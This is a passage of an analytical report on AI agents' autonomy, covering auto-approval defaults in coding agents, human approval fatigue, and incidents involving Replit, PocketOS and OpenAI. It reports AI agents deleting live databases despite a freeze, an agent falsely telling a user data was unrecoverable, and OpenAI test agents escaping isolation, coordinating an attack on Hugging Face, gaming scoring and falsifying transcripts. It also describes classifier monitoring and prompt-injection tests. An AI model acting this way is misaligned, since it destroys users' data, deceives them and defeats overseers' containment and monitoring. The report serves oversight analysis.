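These changes could come from a company trying to avoid its own rules or from one learning to write better ones. Other revisions added restraints, such as the April 2026 change that gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic also said in November that it had met the threshold revised in July, so that revision did not spare the company for long.

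The consequences of meeting the threshold are less clear, because the decision rested on expected future models. Zinner notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that one day earlier, Anthropic had said its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The policy requires an outside review only if a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that crosses the threshold, or if the Trust asks for one. The company may therefore have met the threshold without yet having a model that triggers the review.

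### Restraint beyond the written rules

Some of the best evidence against the claim about commercial pressure comes from decisions that no published rule required. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Yet in April 2026 the company, citing a leap in hacking ability, gave its new Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. In June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model.

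The restriction delayed general sales of Anthropic's most capable class of model by about two months. The research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found that the ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Anthropic therefore had a sound reason for caution, even if the danger was smaller than some headlines suggested. The delay may also have lost Anthropic fewer sales than it seems. If the company was already as short of computing power as it was later that year, it could not have served many more customers.

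OpenAI slowed its training in August after an unreleased model broke into another company's systems during a test. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company paused about two weeks of training meant to prepare models for deployment. It also put on hold its largest planned training run of this kind, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

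OpenAI also began requiring new monitoring for its most capable training runs. The system checks every token and is designed to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It increases the computing required by about 20%, so a fixed number of chips can do only about 83% as much other work. That is a substantial amount of computing to devote to safety, but an alarm does not replace approval before an action, because an agent can delete a great deal in 30 minutes.

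On November 30, less than two weeks after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced a delay that did not follow an accident. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and was moving more than 100 employees from model-building teams to safety and security work. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it also paused the general release of new advanced models.

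*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial" when US competitors are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei wants legislation to set a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

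Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after the announcement. Investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster, but one day's trading is weak evidence that safety is profitable, especially since rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the same weekend. Anthropic had just sold shares to the public, so the timing also fits the economic models in which cash-rich firms can better afford to wait.

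Days before the share sale, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit group, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts the company, but says that at other times it does not. The delays show that commercial pressure does not determine every decision. They are weaker evidence about the autonomy of agents, because they concerned which models to train and sell. Customers' existing agents could keep working with the same permissions.

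### Checking practice against the text

A framework shows what a company said it would do. Readers cannot tell from it how hard the testers looked for problems, whether anyone ignored their objections, or whether the company applied its safeguards to the right models. OpenAI, for example, was not monitoring the model that escaped in the break-in before its August slowdown. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. Safeguards that depend on an estimate of a model's ability fail when the estimate is too low, even if everyone follows the policy.

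Anthropic commissions a yearly outside check of whether it has followed its main procedures, but it does not cover whether Anthropic's decisions were right. Outside assessors have been able to see more since autumn 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

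METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) shows the value and limits of this access. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. It also said that the company's August Risk Report had understated the acceleration, which outsiders could not have discovered by reading the Risk Report. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so readers have to trust METR's judgment on the central point.

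Neither announcement gives the assessors power to stop a release. The assessors can embarrass a company that ignores bad test results, which may be enough when customers and investors are paying attention, but they depend on the company's continued cooperation for access. To assess the claim about commercial pressure, they would need to see the sales forecasts and deadlines that managers had when they approved a model. Neither company has announced that reviewing these is part of the assessors' work.

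### Everyday permissions

Even a perfectly enforced framework would not cover most decisions about agents' autonomy. Anthropic's policy concerns risks such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Ten million failures costing $10,000 each would cause only $100 billion of damage. A company can therefore comply fully with its framework while its customers' agents regularly delete files or pay the wrong supplier.

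The frameworks also focus on new models, but existing models can be given more autonomy. Anthropic must publish a new analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. Changing a default so that an existing coding agent needs fewer approvals does not by itself trigger that requirement, and neither does a customer connecting an agent to its own payment system.

The AI Agent Index, a project led by the University of Cambridge, examined what developers publish about the agents themselves. Its researchers looked for 45 pieces of information on each of 30 prominent agents, or 1,350 in all, using public sources and correspondence with developers up to the end of 2025. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* gives the results. The researchers found no public information for 198 of the 1,350 fields, or about 15%, but the gaps were much larger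 for safety:

| Type of agent | Safety-related fields with no public information |
|---|---|
| Browser agents | 64% |
| Business agents | 63% |
| Chat agents | 43% |

Developers disclosed a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents with what the researchers called frontier levels of autonomy. Of all 30 agents, 25 had no published internal safety results and 23 had no published data from outside tests. Leon Staufer, who led the latest update, said that many developers concentrate on the underlying language model and disclose little about the agent built on top of it. An agent's planning, memory and tools can create dangers that a test of the model alone would miss.

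Developers that published no test results may still have run tests. A company may keep its results private to protect trade secrets, to avoid helping attackers, or because the results are poor. The index therefore cannot show how many of the nine other highly autonomous agents had a safety margin below 1. It also did not compare developers by their financial results, and some of them may have published more since 2025.

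The pattern suggests that publicity and regulation have had more effect on the rarest dangers than on common ones. Browser agents were missing the most safety information and operated at the highest levels of autonomy, where the user mostly approves or observes. They can make purchases and access people's accounts, and security researchers have shown that instructions hidden on a web page can take control of a browser agent.

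## Usage data and a change of default in a coding agent

Safety frameworks leave most everyday permissions to product teams and users. The company that runs a coding agent can see which permissions users choose. In February 2026 Anthropic published figures from millions of interactions with Claude Code and other agents built on its models. Six months later it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. In this mode, a classifier reviews actions in the user's place.

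### What users allow

New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it for 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. At the time, the product asked for approval unless the user changed the setting, so part of the rise may come from people adjusting it to their taste. The more experienced group also excludes anyone who gave up early, and those people may have trusted the agent least.

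Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn runs from the user's instruction until the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic inferred that experienced users watch the work and step in when something goes wrong.

The reasons for interrupting only partly support this. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In another 17% of cases, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Such interruptions keep the work on course, but a harmful command may finish before anyone reacts.

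*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers conducted in August and September 2026. Of these, 65% stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, but only 34% did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. The survey found no sign that developers who gave agents more autonomy made up for it with closer review or extra safeguards. In 48 of 77 comparisons, more autonomy was associated with more frequent approval without close review. The answers are self-reported and the sample was not representative, but the result casts doubt on Anthropic's more reassuring interpretation.

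Differences between developers also explained about 28% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between activities such as testing and planning explained 2%. If habit matters more than the task, developers will give the agent as much freedom on some risky tasks as on safe ones.

### The deployment overhang

Anthropic based its claim of a deployment overhang, or unused room for autonomy, on three observations:

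- The longest runs, at the 99.9th percentile, grew smoothly across model releases, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.
- Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.
- METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, but the 99.9th percentile run lasted only about 42 minutes.

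The longest runs make up one turn in 1,000, so they reflect how a few ambitious users work. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile of turn length fell after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling. The newsletter Latent Space noted that it rebounded when Claude Opus 4.6 was released, so new models may have mattered more than the smooth curve suggests.

The staff figures fit the overhang argument, but they also fit the simpler explanation that the models improved and people had less reason to step in.

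As Anthropic acknowledges, the comparison with METR is not direct, because METR measures how long a task would take a person, while Anthropic measures how long the agent runs. If the agent works seven times as fast as a person, it does 4.9 hours of human work in 42 minutes, which would eliminate the gap.

Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic, reports that since the default changed in August, Claude has worked nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. Because an approval prompt counts as an interruption, removing prompts would lengthen the gaps even if the agent did the same work, so the figure doesn't by itself show that the prompts had been holding the agent back. It also doesn't measure how well the longer runs turned out.

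Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to measuring results. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and uses AI to rate how well each user understood the task.

| User's expertise at the task | Agent's actions per prompt | Sessions with verified success | Sessions with at least partial success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | About 5 | 15% | 77% |
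| Intermediate or higher | Up to about 12, for experts | 28–33% | 91–92% |

Verified success requires evidence such as passing tests, so the low percentages do not mean that most sessions failed. The more important pattern is that people already got more work out of each instruction where the agent was more likely to succeed, but a default applies to novices and experts alike. Anthropic could not see whether anyone later used the code or what damage it did.

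The evidence supports a limited version of the overhang argument, in which people stop the agent more often than is necessary for it to finish its work. None of these figures measure the damage that unsupervised runs cause, so they cannot show whether people stop the agent more often than safety requires.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic justified the new default mainly by arguing that human review had become a habit. Its best-known figure, that users approve 97% of permission prompts, is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because most commands are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex, which does not get tired, approves about 99% of the requests it receives.

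Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of its individual permission requests. Some people reject a plan because they dislike the design, not because it is dangerous. But users evidently do read plans, which arrive less often and explain more than permission requests.

Wu and colleagues asked about seven types of action, from reading secret files to using the internet. Overall, 64% of developers often approved at least one type without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. The share was 70% among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, compared with 43% among those who had not. This association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

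Poor prompts, as well as fatigue, lead people to approve harmful commands. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in real products show only the raw command on a single line. A person who approves a one-line command to run a script may not know what the script does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had not made the command's effect clear.

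Deadlines can also weaken human review, even if no one changes a setting. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A company under commercial pressure may keep its approval rule but give developers too little time to read what they approve.

### From preview to default

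Anthropic introduced auto mode as a preview on March 24, 2026, and recommended using it in isolated environments, where a mistake can do less damage. It released the mode to all users on July 10, five weeks before making it the default on individual and team plans.

In October Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on those plans. By November it was the default for interactive coding sessions on every plan, including for customers who use Claude through other companies' cloud services. Anthropic exempted organisations that have configured Claude Code for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law.

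Before the change, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode with almost no approval prompts. The classifier would add a check to those sessions, but people who had chosen that mode kept it unless they accepted an offer to switch. The new default automatically moved people who had left the approval prompts on.

By June, nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules, so the classifier now checks commands that those rules used to let through unreviewed.

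Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, although Claude still asks when the user's instructions depend on an answer. This can remove a safeguard that is separate from approvals. The February study found that Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and called such pauses an important kind of oversight.

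### The evidence for the change

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a specially built environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with the classifier's on the same commands. It also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged, and used an AI model to grade the harm in each.

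| Measure | Human review | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands stopped, all test sessions | 13.6% | 89% |
| Dangerous commands stopped early in a session | About 17% | About the same as later |
| Dangerous commands stopped after 50 or more prompts | About 5% | About the same as earlier |
| Flagged real sessions with serious unintended harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |

Serious harm here means damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, when the user had not explicitly asked for it.

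The gap between the classifier and the testers in the tester study is too large to be due to chance. The classifier stopped 800 commands that testers approved, while testers stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%. Keeping habitual human review as a second check would have added little.

The decline in the share of dangerous commands that testers caught, from 17% to 5%, is good evidence of approval fatigue. But fatigue cannot be the main problem, because testers missed about 83% of these commands even early on. They were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. They may also have assumed that a test environment was safe. A developer looking at a command that would erase their own company's data might do much better.

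Anthropic designed the comparison to test whether auto mode was as safe as an average user clicking through prompts, and it clearly was. The company did not test auto mode against fewer, clearer prompts or against a reviewer with time to read them. If the company's own prompts make dangerous commands hard to spot, a low human score partly reflects a flaw in the product.

The flagged sessions involve real work, which makes them more relevant in one way, but they are a selected sample. They came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. Auto mode was optional in May and June, so the people who used it had chosen it and may have had safer projects or better backups. The sessions with manual approval may have included commands that users' own rules allowed without a prompt.

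Outside organisations ran some of the other tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier, and after Anthropic strengthened it, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo kept some of the attacks secret so Anthropic could not adapt the classifier to them. Trajectory Labs tested 72 scenarios in which outside content contained hidden malicious instructions meant to take over the agent. It ran each scenario ten times, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode.

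By the rule of three, 720 independent attempts without a success would rule out success rates above about 0.4%. If the ten attempts at a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the evidence is closer to that from 72 independent attempts, and the limit is about 4%. The classifier also explains only part of the result, since only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it.

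The programmer Simon Willison accepted that auto mode was better than constant approval requests, but pointed out that it still missed 11% of dangerous commands and asked for more independent confirmation that it resists attacks. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an outside test using deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported for an earlier version.

### The measured catch rate in the economic model

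The earlier model of when to drop human review assumed that reviewing a task costs $2 and a failure costs $10,000. If a developer's time costs $100 an hour, $2 pays for about 24 prompts at three seconds each. If the agent attempts a damaging action in one task out of 1,000, the expected loss without any check is $10 per task.

| Who checks | Share of failures caught | Loss prevented per task |
|---|---|---|
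| Tester after 50 or more prompts | 5% | $0.50 |
| Average tester | 13.6% | $1.36 |
| Tester early in a session | 17% | $1.70 |
| Careful reviewer in the original example | 50% | $5.00 |
| Classifier | 89% | $8.90 |

A $2 review would not be worthwhile at any of the testers' catch rates. At a catch rate of 13.6%, review breaks even for society at the 15 failures per 10,000 tasks worked out earlier, but a firm that bears 30% of the harm would drop review at any failure rate below about 49 per 10,000.

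Anthropic's decision is easier to defend because it replaced human review with a classifier rather than simply dropping it. At the measured rates, the expected loss per task is $1.10 with the classifier and $8.64 with human review, which costs another $2. If people review the way the testers did, and we ignore the small cost of running the classifier, the switch is an improvement at any failure rate. Under those assumptions, the safety margin is well above 1 and the autonomy is not premature.

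This conclusion depends on the test results carrying over to real work. It also assumes that people use the agent for the same amount of work after the change, which is unlikely when the purpose of the change is to let them do more.

### How much extra use would cancel the gain

Alongside the safety data, Anthropic reported that business users of auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes. The mode may not account for all of this commercial gain, because these developers chose to use it, and enthusiastic users probably submit more code anyway. The figure also doesn't measure the value of the submissions.

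If people ran more than about 2.6 times as many sessions after the switch to auto mode, total harm would rise even though each session was safer. Out of 1,000 flagged sessions with manual approval, 63 would contain serious unintended harm. At auto mode's rate of 2.4%, it would take 2,625 sessions to produce the same number.

A 25% increase in use would produce 30 harmful sessions, still well below 63. But some people increase their use much more. Vorwerck quotes Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, who usually has three or four sessions running in auto mode at once. For someone who previously ran one session at a time, running three would raise the expected number of harmful sessions from 63 to 72. That person would also get far more work done, so the harm per piece of work would still be lower.

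The calculation assumes that the safety system flags the same share of sessions in both modes, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't give those shares. If the system flagged 1% of sessions with manual approval and 3% of those in auto mode, the overall rates of serious harm would be 0.063% and 0.072%, and auto mode would be slightly worse even without extra use. The system could plausibly flag longer sessions with more ambitious tasks more often.

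Extra code also puts more pressure on the next check, when someone reviews a change before adding it to the project. The website Amplifying examined 230 agent-written changes that larger public projects accepted in May and June 2026 and found that 44% had no human reviewer. The sample is small, and the developer directing the agent may have read the code without being listed as a reviewer. But a company cannot count on later review to catch what the classifier misses unless it knows the review happens.

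### Careful reviewers and costly mistakes

Users who carefully review each action have more to lose from the new default. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to go beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action.

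Such people are a sizeable minority. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 36% of developers reported that they did not often approve any of the seven types of action without close review. Some may overestimate their own care. The rest would be relying on a classifier that could be worse than their own review, unless they had already chosen another setting or switched back.

The cost of a mistake matters as much as the reviewer's skill. In the example above, a perfect reviewer would prevent only $1.10 more loss per task than the classifier, which is less than the $2 the review costs. If a failure cost $1 million instead of $10,000, the same reviewer would prevent $110 more loss per task than the classifier. With failures that expensive, even a reviewer as inattentive as the average tester would be worth adding to the classifier if the agent failed in more than about one task in 2,900.

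Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that run a live service, and says in its documentation that auto mode does not guarantee safety. Among the customers Vorwerck interviewed, an engineer at the software company Gusto checks each action by hand when working on production systems, and Zhou reviews comments on colleagues' code before Claude sends them. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so they may be more careful than most.

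Advice protects only people who read it and remember to change the setting. A company can instead write rules that make auto mode ask before particular actions. These rules need not bring back constant interruptions, because in the February study only 0.8% of agents' actions through Anthropic's public interface for developers appeared irreversible. An AI model made that estimate from limited information, and a series of reversible actions can still add up to serious damage. Even so, carefully reviewing 0.8% of actions is much more realistic than reviewing all of them.

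The extension to other Claude apps is harder to assess. Anthropic says it used its findings to strengthen auto mode across its products, but the data it published with the change are specifically about Claude Code. According to the February study, software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and compare the results before releasing them. Email has no equivalent of a test suite, and a message sent to the wrong client cannot be undone by restoring a previous version. Anthropic may have test results for the other apps, but the published evidence does not show that their safety margin is above 1.

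### Other companies' defaults

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, changed its default before Anthropic did. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, the company stopped offering new users its "Ask Every Time" setting on May 22, 2026, though they can get the same behaviour by leaving their list of permitted actions empty. A week later, it made automated review the recommended default. Cursor reports that about 7% of chats with automated review are interrupted.

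Cursor also steered existing users towards the new mode. In July, someone complained on Cursor's user forum, in the thread *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, that the setting kept changing back to automated review. A reply explained that the approval prompt contained a box, ticked by default, that turned the mode on. Anyone who approved a command without unticking the box gave the agent more autonomy for all later commands. Claude Code's prompts also offer a switch to auto mode, but the user has to select it.

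In April, OpenAI added automated review to Codex as an option. In May, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* described a more restrictive default, in which Codex worked in a sandbox without network access and followed a policy that set when it had to stop and ask for approval. In an illustration based on OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval, but only three did with automated review.

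Trębacz and colleagues gave both safety and productivity as reasons for the option. They argued that frustrated users turn off all protection, and that a team of agents cannot stop every few minutes to wait for permission. In their tests, the reviewer stopped about 90% of actions in which an agent overstepped its instructions. Anthropic reported 89% for its similar tool, though the two companies used different tests. Despite the similar results, OpenAI did not make its reviewer the default that spring.

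The three companies introduced automated review within about ten weeks of each other. Competition could explain the timing, but so could a shared technical advance, since each company needed a model that could judge actions quickly and cheaply. User demand also played a part. Before auto mode existed, Zhou had started building a similar tool at Nuro because engineers hated approving prompts and the company considered skipping them too dangerous.

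Disappointing returns explain the pattern less well. Anthropic also gave up some revenue to make the change, because it stopped charging individual and team customers for the extra computing the classifier uses and planned to do the same for the rest. But although Anthropic introduced the new default on fixed-fee plans first, customers who pay by the token received it soon after, so the order is weaker evidence against a revenue motive than it appeared in August.

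## Incidents with AI agents and who paid for them

Sellers test coding agents in environments they build for testing. Accidents in real use show which safeguards were missing and who paid for the damage. In July 2025, an agent that Replit sells to write and run code deleted a customer's live database. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

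| Question | Replit | PocketOS | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product or experiment? | Product | Product | In-house experiment |
| Who set the agent's permissions? | Mostly Replit | PocketOS and its suppliers | OpenAI |
| Evidence of commercial pressure | None public | The customer's accusation | California's allegation |
| Missing safeguard | A separate live database | Narrower access and delayed deletion | Effective isolation and monitoring |
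| Who bore the first loss? | The customer | PocketOS and its customers | Hugging Face |

### Replit's deleted database

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out Replit's agent when it deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reported that this happened during a "code and action freeze", when nothing was supposed to change. Lemkin had also told the agent to show him every proposed change before making it.

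The product does not seem to have enforced the freeze. Afterwards, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company was automatically separating customers' live and development databases. He also promised a planning-only mode, in which customers could discuss changes with the agent without risking their code.

In the economic models, a firm drops human review because checking every task is expensive. Separating two databases is mostly a one-off engineering job, so the cost of review does not explain why Replit had not done it. Replit may have hurried the product to market or not foreseen the problem. Fortune reported no deadline or sales target that would help show which.

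The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself. A false report like this can add weeks of work to a reversible failure, because a user who believed it might rebuild the database instead of restoring it.

Masad offered Lemkin a refund, according to SFist (2025). If Lemkin lost $10,000 worth of time and got back $500, for example, Replit would have covered 5% of the direct loss. Replit also had to pay for the new safeguards and may have lost customers because of the publicity.

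### PocketOS and its suppliers

The company PocketOS was using Cursor's coding agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On April 24, the agent deleted PocketOS's live database and its backups with one command to Railway, the company's cloud provider, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The deletion took nine seconds, so a check could only have helped if it came before the command or delayed its effect.

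Several companies could have prevented the loss. PocketOS let the agent work on live systems instead of in a test environment, as TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* points out. The company's founder, Jer Crane, blamed an access token with overly broad permissions and the lack of a confirmation step. Railway's system let a single command delete both the data and the backups. Cursor and Anthropic supplied the agent that issued the command. When several companies control a safeguard, each may assume that another has taken care of it.

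Railway later restored the data, apparently in full. According to Tom's Hardware, it also broadened a policy that delays deletions by 48 hours. Such a delay gives people time to notice a mistake without having to approve each action. It works well for a missing database but less well for a few wrong prices that nobody spots until the following month.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Crane accuses the industry of marketing AI safety "faster than it ships it". He had just lost his data and had good reason to blame his suppliers, so his post is not neutral evidence of their motives. The claim about disappointing returns would also need evidence from PocketOS, such as a plan to give the agent more access because AI had saved too little.

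Some of PocketOS's customers cannot run their businesses without its software. They had not chosen the agent or its permissions, but they bore part of the loss.

Four weeks after the deletion, Cursor stopped offering new users the setting that required approval every time. Cursor evidently did not see the accident as a reason to keep that option prominent. But the change does not show that Cursor ignored the danger, because it was also promoting automated review, which might have blocked the command.

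The Replit and PocketOS agents both wrote confessions when their users asked what had happened, and these made headlines. The confessions are poor evidence of the cause, because a language model composes such an explanation afterwards, and it may sound convincing without describing what led to the command. Logs of the agent's actions and permissions are much better evidence.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

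OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation, to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to take part in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

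The agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually trying to pass tasks that errors in the test had made impossible to complete as intended. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

Failure rates are harder to estimate when agents influence one another. If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents, about 2.3% joined the attack, but they did not join independently, because agents shared ideas, gave one another assignments and drew in new arrivals. The rule of three assumes that trials are independent, so thousands of single-agent runs without a failure would be weak evidence of how a large group might behave.

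The agents also falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, though all the falsification the researchers saw was small in scale. A company that relies on an agent's own records to justify more autonomy needs some way to check those records.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to use AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse much of the material. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove confidential information. The investigators say that, except where noted, it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes, and they asked about the agents' behaviour rather than the company's budgets and deadlines.

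### What California alleges

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that the attack was foreseeable and resulted from a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It makes several more specific allegations:

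- OpenAI deliberately left out or removed protections when it trained and tested models.
- In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped the test environment.
- It learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.
- It admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

The state makes these allegations "on information and belief", which means it believes them but has not yet proved them. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singled it out over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and to its stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

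If the state proves its account of OpenAI's motives, that would be evidence that companies cut safety to grow or keep up with rivals, but not that they do it because of disappointing returns. The case could produce better evidence than any public source so far, because a court can order a company to hand over emails and forecasts. The state complains that OpenAI has so far answered its subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

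*OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (PYMNTS, 2026) says that when a lab's test agents break into another company's systems, the victim pays for the clean-up. California wants to move some of that cost to OpenAI. It is asking the court to make the company return money that people and organisations lost, pay $2,500 per violation (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026), and give up any profits from the alleged practices (Boone).

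The size of the penalty depends on what counts as a violation. At $2,500 per violation, 80 losses of control would cost each defendant $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If a court instead counted misleading assurances to the public, a million of them would cost $2.5 billion. Profits may also be hard to identify, since OpenAI was not selling the agents' work in the test.

OpenAI could face claims elsewhere. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces that a group of state attorneys general wants answers about the incident. It says OpenAI "released" an experimental model, which could give the impression that customers were using it.

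### A test is not a sale

The break-in is weak evidence about the autonomy companies grant in order to sell agents. No customer had asked for fewer approvals, and OpenAI earned nothing from the agents' work. Developers also have a legitimate reason to remove some protections in a test, because they need to know what a model can do if someone bypasses them. A company that never ran such tests might have fewer incidents but know much less about its products.

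The incident is more informative about containment. OpenAI gave the agents a lot of freedom inside the test environment, which was safe only if they could not get out. If OpenAI had seen signs of earlier escapes, as California alleges, it could not have ruled out another, and the test's safety margin was probably below 1.

Commercial pressure can also affect internal tests. A developer rushing to release a model may build the test environment too quickly or leave alerts unread. But the Replit and PocketOS incidents bear more directly on the claim, because both involved a paying customer and an agent doing ordinary work.

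Impossible tasks are one danger that does carry over to companies, where an agent may receive a task it cannot complete by permitted means and its manager may not know this. A commercial agent therefore needs an acceptable way to report failure, but under outcome-based pricing its seller earns nothing when the agent fails.

### Incident counts without a denominator

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. We can't tell from that number how dangerous agents are without knowing how many tasks they completed. The rate would be about one in 10,000 if they completed two million tasks, or one in ten million if they completed two billion.

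The incident count can rise even as safety improves. If incidents triple in a year while agents do ten times as much work, the failure rate has fallen by 70%. The count is also incomplete, because companies have little reason to publicise their own accidents, and the press is more likely to report a deleted database than a corrupted spreadsheet.

The same problem affects comparisons between settings. Of the 290 reports of file damage mentioned earlier, 28% involved automatic approval, while 20% to just over 40% of Claude Code sessions used it. On these figures, automatic approval does not look more dangerous than the alternative. But the two sources cover different products, and people may use automatic approval for longer or safer tasks, so the comparison is inconclusive.

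Incident databases can also overstate losses, so totals based on them could be too high. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that publishes AI-generated summaries of news reports. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) describes permanent data loss, although Lemkin recovered his data. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. Crane had called his post a "30-hour timeline", but the service was not necessarily down for all of that time, and Railway later restored the data.

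Surveys and tallies from security companies need extra caution. Cyera sells software for protecting data and controlling agents, so it benefits if readers worry about agents. That affects which cases it looks for and how it presents them, though it does not make the cases false.

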